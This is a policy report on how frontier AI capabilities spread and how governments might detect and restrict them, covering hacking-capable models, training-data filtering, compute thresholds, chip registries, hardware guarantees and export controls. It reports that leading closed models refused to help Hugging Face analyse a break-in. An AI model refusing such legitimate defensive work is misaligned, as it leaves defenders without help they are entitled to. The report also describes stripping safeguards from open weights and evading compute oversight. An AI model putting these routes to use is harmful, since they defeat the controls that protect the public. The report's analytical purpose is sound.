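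Some of what Mythos could do was already widely available in April. The security company AISLE showed other models the pieces of code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicised. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). Results for a second flaw, in OpenBSD, were mixed, and one open model classified the faulty code as safe. AISLE had also done part of the work by choosing which code to show, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. The time an ability takes to spread therefore depends a lot on how narrowly one defines it.

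The experiment has no control group, so we cannot tell how much Anthropic's restriction slowed anyone down. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month, and Z.ai may have been on course to build GLM-5.3 whatever Anthropic did. The restriction kept most outsiders from training on Mythos's answers, but an open developer still caught up. This fits Commey's point that closing one route adds little delay if others stay open.

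The restriction kept Mythos itself from spreading to everyone in April, and the partners used the time to look for flaws. But many organisations may have had too little time to install the repairs. If they take six months on average, and the times vary as Commey's model assumes, about 53% would have finished when GLM-5.3 arrived four and a half months later, and the rest would still have been exposed.

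### Can safety travel with the weights?

If the weights of powerful models will become public within months, it would help to make the models safe before publication. A company's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover copies that other people run, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards built into the weights.

A more durable approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. To test this in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. An automatic filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a second program then checked the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

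The filtered models scored close to chance on tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards, and most of those safeguards failed after very little retraining.

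This protection is incomplete. When the researchers put the missing information into a question, the filtered models could use it, so a model connected to a search engine might retrieve what its developer had removed. The filtered models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a larger model may work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Later work is more encouraging, because it found that filtering worked better as models grew. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge out of the training data as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered model knew only as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. That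 model was still far smaller than the ones companies sell, so developers need to test the method at full scale.

Filtering training text suits biology better than coding. A model can write good software without knowing how to grow a virus, and few customers other than some biologists would miss that knowledge. But a hacker needs largely the same skills as a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and working out what a program will do with an unexpected input. A filter that removed all of these skills would ruin the model for its main customers. Developers also train models by letting them practise on programming tasks that a computer can mark automatically, so a model may rediscover techniques that its developer removed from the text.

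Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this. The company removed hacking material from both the text and the practice tasks, but the model still solved about four in five problems on its hacking test and outperformed its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, which is a more modest goal than keeping a fixed level of ability away from criminals.

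Chinese regulators may eventually require more. In October 2026 they proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of AI tools that help find software flaws. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could slow the spread of hacking ability from China, which makes most of the leading open models. Neither these controls nor filtering would affect copies people have already downloaded.

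## Can unsafe development be detected and stopped?

A law against unsafe AI development deters a company only if the company expects cheating to cost more than it brings in. Suppose that a developer would gain *B* by breaking the rule, that inspectors would catch it with probability *p*, and that the fine is *F*. The fine then costs the developer *pF* on average, and it deters when

*pF* > *B*

If skipping a safety procedure saves a developer $10 million and the fine is $50 million, the chance of being fined has to exceed 20% for skipping it to lose money on average. If the state also took back the $10 million, a chance of about 17% would be enough.

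If a violation saved this company €10 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter it even if the state caught every offender. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million, which would deter the same violation if inspectors caught just over 3% of offenders. But if the company expected to earn €1 billion by finishing first, a €300 million fine would not be enough even if every offender were caught. The EU's power to take a model off the market may then matter more than the fine, because it removes the gain.

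The inequality also assumes that the developer can pay and wants to avoid paying. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't lose $50 million, and someone who wants to cause mass death may not care about any penalty. To stop such a person, the police need a very high chance of detecting the work early.

### What an inspector can observe

Large projects are hard to hide. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 H100 chips busy for about 23 days if each ran at half its top speed. The chips and their servers would draw roughly 130 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The electricity company would notice, and satellites could photograph the cooling equipment. But sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring, draw about 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars.

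When a developer rents chips, the cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. But the developer can use a front company to hide their identity, or divide the work between several providers.

People can also provide evidence, since hundreds of engineers may know about a large project and one of them may talk. A halt in publishing can be evidence too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Someone who retrains a downloaded model at home is harder to detect, because they need no colleagues or cloud account and would not have published anything in the first place.

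### Compute thresholds

Legislators favour thresholds based on training compute because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the US Commerce Department considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance when it chose 10^26 operations as the threshold for its short-lived rule on exporting model weights.

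In 2026, governments still depend on developers to do this calculation honestly. The Biden administration had planned a second way to check on them. CEPA's *Curbing Code* describes a proposal that would have required both leading developers and cloud companies to report to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

A compute threshold also misses most changes to existing models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Retraining a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of California's threshold. Eight H100s could do it in about four hours. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such retraining would also cover thousands of students and small companies. As training requires less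 compute, a fixed threshold will also miss more new models.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights using machines on three continents, connected over the internet. By the same rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, below every threshold now in law. Training a frontier model this way would be harder, because the sites would have to exchange far more data. A legal threshold can apply to the total compute across all the sites, but an inspector who visits only one will see a small part of the run.

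### Chip registries and location checks

A registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes also registering chip factories and large data centres, so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

The United States does not have this kind of overview. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the government should at least be able to see any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world.

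Location checks test whether a chip is still where the registry lists it. In the strictest version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the computer times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays. A disconnected chip sends no reply, so an inspector has to go and look for it.

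The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies and timed signals. The chip industry's association publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

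In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach this bill and two others on chips to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measures will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the March version of the bill for accepting "periodic" inspections, because an owner who can predict the date could move smuggled chips in or out before the inspector arrives. It also objects that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose its first requirements. Rehman has no legal background, but the quoted text of the bill supports both criticisms. Nvidia has developed its own system for detecting diverted chips, Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang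 grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

### Chips that check the rules themselves

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would check the computation itself. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", which could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and block forbidden jobs. The device would disable itself if someone tampered with it.

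Rival countries would all have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make one and put both in every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. They think the plan would still be viable even if this raised the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they test one in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one of *n* doctored devices is 1 − 0.999^*n*. The formula is the same as for unsafe builds, but here large numbers help the inspector. They would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored devices and would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000, but they would miss a batch of 16 more than 98% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret frontier project, but not against someone who wants a few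 chips to retrain a model. Aarne and Petrie add that breaking into a single device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

FlexHEGs were still a proposal in late 2026. Commercial security chips already have some of the necessary features, but Aarne and Petrie doubt these designs would be secure enough for a treaty between rivals. The millions of AI chips already in use have no guarantee processor, so a treaty would need a separate way to track them until they wore out.

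The table shows which activities each method would reveal.

| | Compute threshold | Chip registry | Location check | FlexHEGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret large run at one site | only if the developer reports it | yes, if the chips are registered | only if the chips have moved | yes |
| Large run spread over many sites | only if someone adds up the sites | partly | only if the chips have moved | yes, if every site uses them |
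| Renting chips in another country | only if the developer reports it | no | no | yes |
| Small run on data-centre chips | no | no | no | possibly |
| Changing a downloaded model on a home graphics card | no | no | no | no |

The last cell is "no" because Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

American export controls on AI chips are the largest attempt so far to control who can train powerful models, though they aim to hold back China rather than to make developers careful. Some restricted chips have reached China despite the controls.

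On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). A year earlier he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He blamed the smuggling on a complicated supply chain, in which the smuggler may be a customer of a customer of a customer (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

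Senators asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang most about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to examine some of the chips in its data centres, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips.

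Huang's admission is credible because it damages his own company, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. In the Megaspeed story, Nvidia grew more suspicious when a customer resisted an ordinary visit. One simple improvement could be for a regulator to automatically suspend sales to any buyer who turns inspectors away.

Renting chips may matter as much as smuggling them. A Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia over the internet, and ChinaTalk estimates that such arrangements supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November now requires licences for much of this business, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). McGuire says that the owner of a large data centre can still rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 800 H100s without a licence. At half speed, 800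 H100s could match DeepSeek-R1's training run in about four months, but they would take eight years to reach 10^26 operations. The cap is therefore a serious obstacle to building a leading model but a minor one to matching older models.

The same rule requires licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries. He also criticises the rule for not applying inside the United States, since Chinese companies could rent chips in Virginia.

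Enforcement had been weak before. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China need a licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says this suggests that American firms may have made such sales for over a year. The buyers could keep using the chips. McGuire adds that Chinese companies illicitly had millions of chips made at TSMC. ChinaTalk complains that nobody faced consequences and calls for a penalty as memorable as the almost $9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas paid in 2014 for violating American sanctions. In the inequality, both *p* and *F* have been too small.

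Even leaky chip controls may have had an effect. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so a severe chip shortage has not caused a long delay. Terrorist groups would find smuggling harder than Chinese companies do, because they have less money and fewer respectable partners, but they would also need far fewer chips.

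### Where export controls can reach open weights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had used them on an AI model instead of on chips. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, in Tech Policy Press, explains that foreign customers received access to the model's abilities but not the model itself.

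The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the chokepoint must be physical, so that officials can track goods by serial number.

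The best time to stop an unsafe open-weight model is before its weights are published. A government can order a developer on its own territory not to release a model, but American law gives the US government little help in doing so. Export rules do not cover published technology, and *Harvard Law Review* suggests that even Anthropic might have used the exception for widely available software. *The Open Weight Paradox* considers the cancelled export rule of January 2025 largely symbolic, partly because it kept the exemption for published technology.

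National Law Review describes two further gaps in that rule. The rule did not control closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced open model, so each stronger open model would have exempted more closed ones. And someone who modified an open model needed a licence only after adding at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training, far more than ordinary retraining would use.

After a model is published, the main remaining way to restrict its use is through hardware. The largest open models need data-centre chips, so controls on those chips, or government orders to American cloud companies, could still hinder people who want to use them. These measures would not affect small models that run on a desktop computer.

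Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for banning open models that fail a safety review. It compares the objection that criminals would download them anyway to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." A ban could get a model removed from Hugging Face and American clouds, which would stop many casual users. But police can't find every copy of a file, so they couldn't confiscate a model the way they confiscate guns.

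China is better placed to stop Chinese models at the source. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft controls of 16 October would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence to export another 26. Exporters must already register before they sell such a technology abroad, license it to foreigners or transfer control of it. Publishing a model's weights under a free licence might count as licensing, but the draft does not clearly define what it means to export a model.

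### Encryption, uranium and anthrax

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies before, with very different results.

American law once treated strong encryption as a munition, and software companies generally had to sell weakened versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the export rules, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the source code as a book, which people could legally carry abroad and scan.

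The controls failed because foreigners could write encryption software themselves and because online businesses everywhere needed it. The government abandoned most of the controls in 2000, after they had kept many people on weak encryption for years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would, because the material for a bomb comes from large plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency count their nuclear material. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American promises of protection also persuaded several allies to go without nuclear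 weapons.

Nuclear inspections have also failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers, including the right to take samples at undeclared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

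A frontier data centre is similar to a uranium enrichment plant in size and cost. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium because the owner's stock is short, but they can't detect stolen model weights this way because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Inspections would have been difficult because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001.

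The convention may still have limited biological weapons. No government now openly defends having them, so scientists who work on them must do so in secret, and terrorists can't buy them from a legitimate industry. But armies might have lost interest even without a treaty, because germs are slow and hard to aim. Armies are very unlikely to lose interest in powerful AI, so an AI ban without inspections would probably restrain them less.

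Inspection has worked best where the dangerous activity needed scarce material that few honest people wanted. Encryption needed no scarce material, and many honest people wanted it. Training a frontier model currently needs scarce chips, although many honest companies want them, so governments can hope to police training about as well as they have policed uranium. Changing a published model needs little that is scarce, so policing that would be more like trying to recall the encryption program PGP.

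### The cost to privacy and research

Watching a few hundred large data centres would not reduce most people's privacy, though companies might worry about their trade secrets. Watching all cloud customers would be more intrusive and would produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of a million customers are planning an attack, and a monitoring program catches all ten but also flags 1% of the innocent. Investigators would have about 10,000 suspects, of whom only ten would be guilty. To catch people who modify models at home, a government would have to monitor private computers, which comes close to Bostrom's panopticon.

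Hardware controls can also give governments too much power over one another. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed the guarantee processor alone might hide flaws in it and later use them to restrict a rival's chips. This is one reason they propose that each bloc check the other's work.

Restrictions on publishing model weights may conflict with the right to free speech. In 1999 a US federal appeals court ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, though it later withdrew the ruling. It is less clear that weights are speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system, which might include a short deadline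 for the decision and a quick appeal to a court.

Researchers and small companies would lose the most from a broad ban. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The article recommends, much as Howard does, that governments punish harmful conduct rather than restrict code. Punishment would come too late for an attack that killed millions, but a rule that stopped only models with a demonstrated ability to help with such an attack would burden far fewer people than a ban on every open model from China.

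### Could the United States and China cooperate against others?

The ten companies that make today's capable models are all American or Chinese except Mistral. If both governments stopped their companies from publishing models that failed a common test, terrorists would have far fewer capable models to download.

The United States and China set a precedent for cooperation in 2004, when both voted for United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Neither had to give up any of its own weapons. Specialists from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019.

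The US and Chinese governments have become more willing to restrict open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that both signalled plans to do so in July 2026. Washington wanted to protect American investment and Beijing was considering export restrictions on its own technology, so their motives differ from those of a joint campaign against terrorism.

Distrust is a smaller obstacle to an agreement to keep weapons from terrorists than to one in which governments restrain each other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they find two main difficulties. The gains from breaking the promise might eventually exceed any penalty, and a government's intentions might change once it had overwhelming power. Both problems are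 smaller for a promise to keep weapons from terrorists, because neither government would normally gain by breaking it. The exception is a government that wants to keep criminal hackers well equipped as its proxies.

Cooperation on detection would be harder. A registry that could find a terrorist group's chips would also find the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent, so the Chinese government would have good reason to reject it. The US government would be equally reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. The two governments could start with measures that reveal little about their own projects, such as a shared test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, warnings about particular groups, and prompt notice when somebody steals a dangerous model's weights.

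## Does wider access help attackers or defenders more?

The United States and China could use a shared test to establish that a model is dangerous, but they would still have to decide whether withholding it protects anyone. Withholding a model also delays defenders, such as a hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software. Whether people end up safer depends on who can get a similar model elsewhere and on the offence-defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more). There is a lot of evidence about hacking from 2026, some of it contradictory. There is much less evidence about biology, where defence is slower.

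### Who has to wait for a substitute

Commey divides the people who want a withheld model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state hackers and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunists attack only if a capable model is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software and protect computer systems, and most of them don't have the options that sophisticated adversaries have.

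The model gives adversaries and defenders each a constant rate *λ* of finding an adequate substitute. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is then

1 − e^(−*λt*)

and its average wait is 1/*λ*. Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, so each group gains whatever chance it was still missing.

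| Group | Has a substitute after one year if the developer withholds the model | Added by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunists with no substitute | about 0% | almost 100 percentage points |

At these rates, publishing the weights helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. Whether to publish also depends on what each group does with its access. Suppose a point of access does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Defenders gain 11 points more than sophisticated adversaries, but opportunists gain almost 100 points. Publishing therefore does more good than harm only if a point of access does less than about 11% as much harm in opportunists' hands as in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Commey would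 also count it against publishing that nobody can recall published weights.

Other rates reverse the comparison between adversaries and defenders. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publishing would add 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders. These rates might apply in a field where the defenders are a few large companies with early access to the best models and the adversaries are isolated amateurs.

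### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies, and each is best under some assumptions.

| Policy | When it does best in the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer's servers | opportunists would do severe harm, and adversaries find substitutes slowly |
| Early access for selected defenders, then publication | opportunists would do a lot of harm, but wide defensive access is still valuable |
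| Immediate publication with safeguards | opportunists would do moderate harm, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly |
| Immediate publication with few restrictions | opportunists would do very little harm |

Users can remove the safeguards in the third policy. Commey argues that sophisticated adversaries will do so but casual misusers may not bother. The illustrative figures assume that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. The 62% figure is probably too high for a popular model, because Hugging Face already lists thousands of models with their refusals removed, and an opportunist only has to find the right one to download.

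Early access works only if the selected defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at a rate *μ*, and the developer publishes after *τ* years, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. Commey sets *μ* at 2.5 a year, so defenders need almost five months on average. A one-year head start then works 70% of the time. A two-week head start, as long as Z.ai's delay before it published GLM-5.3, would work only 9% of the time. Keeping the weights private forever would raise the figure to just 72%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, even a full year would have an 11% chance.

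Under Commey's illustrative values, the best policy is to publish after 1.72 years of early access, which is slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey says not to treat the 1.72 years as a recommendation, and varies 13 of the assumptions in 2,048 combinations. Publishing immediately with safeguards is best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%.

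These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access won 32.3% of the time with wider ranges for the assumptions and 7.7% with narrower ranges. The illustrative values also set the general benefits of safeguarded open weights, such as privacy and competition, at more than four times those of controlled access, so part of the case for openness is an assumption of the model.

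Commey's model also starts by assuming that everyone can use published weights immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, so a small hospital may be able to download the weights but not run them. When Commey added delays between publication and use, immediate publication beat early access only if defenders started using the AI sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

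### When both sides search harder

Publishing a model that finds software flaws lets attackers and defenders both search harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examined who gains when both sides increase their efforts. In their model, a program contains *N* unknown flaws. Attackers find *A* of them, and defenders independently find *D* and repair them. The number that attackers can still use is, on average,

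*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

For a program with 100 flaws, equal effort on both sides gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both sides mostly helps attackers. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, defenders have repaired so many that further effort by both sides starts to help defenders instead. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacker can break through gaps in a thinly held border, but if both sides add enough troops, the defender can close the gaps.

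This result is encouraging for the long run, but it assumes nobody adds new flaws and defenders repair everything they find. If defenders repair only a share *f* of the flaws they find, attackers can use *A* × (1 − *fD*/*N*) flaws. When *f* is 50% and both sides find all 100 flaws, attackers can still use 50, twice as many as at the worst point in the table. More effort on both sides eventually helps defenders only if they repair more than half of what they find.

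Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that automated tools may lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. This could well happen if both sides search with similar AI models. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, is the best available test of how fast defenders use access to fix flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and that Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about another 4,866.

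The actual repair record is better than that. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 repairs among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. The 629 include repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

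The same article reports that by May, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about. The number of reports has since grown almost tenfold while the share fixed has hardly changed, although the later figures also include minor flaws. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

The main obstacle is that someone has to check each finding before it is worth fixing. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate findings, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones.

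VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls these results a failure because the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes in the eight weeks to 2 November. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, as Cornelißen points out, and maintainers may have had little time to deal with the newest reports. But open-source maintainers still seem to be repairing far less than half of what AI finds. A better model would do little to fix this, since they need money and help checking reports. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, an organisation that verifies AI-assisted findings and passes them to the right defenders, but it gave no figures for repairs.

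### Attacks in 2026

The number of software flaws publicly recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A researcher at VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited rises as the total grows. In 2025, 1.4% of the total was about 670 flaws, while 1.4% of 100,000 would be 1,400. Comparing shares is also unreliable, because more organisations may now register flaws, which raises the number of records without making anyone less safe. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number registered.

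Direct counts of exploited flaws rose much more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 884 flaws that attackers first exploited in 2025. VulnCheck found nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. The magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. VulnCheck's researcher concluded in July that frontier models were more likely to help defenders.

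But the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80. About 40,000 of the year's flaws became public between the end of August and mid-November, so most of those had been public for less than 80 days when VulnCheck calculated the 1.4%. Attackers may still exploit many of them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers used software designed for security testing, and in some cases broke into systems or disrupted services. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that they exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and that the main change was speed. Counts of newly recorded flaws miss such attacks almost entirely, which may be why those counts seem to conflict with the NCSC's report.

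The attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Open weights therefore helped some attackers, but others still gained access to models whose weights were private. Price probably matters as much as skill. Commey cites AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, not counting labour.

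TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that by December there were so many attacks that one gang told an American company that was ready to pay that it was too busy. The article also suggests that hurried security updates caused several of November's large computer outages. Defenders who install fixes faster to keep up with attacks can therefore cause damage themselves.

None of this shows what would have happened if fewer open models had existed. The NCSC expects AI mainly to increase the scale of existing attack techniques, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The defences against those techniques, such as strong passwords, up-to-date devices and backups, are familiar and cheap, and an organisation can adopt them without access to a frontier model.

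### Defenders whom closed models refused

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case of a restriction that hurt defenders. Leading closed models refused to analyse the attack, so the company's staff had to use the open model GLM-5.2 to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face said the AI analysis took hours, when the job would usually take days.

Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders in such an attack need nearly the best models "within hours or even minutes". After the incident, OpenAI let Hugging Face use its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record. This will help Hugging Face next time, but a company that applies for special access during an attack may get it too late.

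Hugging Face said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Commey suggests two arrangements that would not require publishing anything: a private copy of a model for operators of critical infrastructure, and an emergency mode that a company with a closed model opens to identified responders, keeping detailed records of its use.

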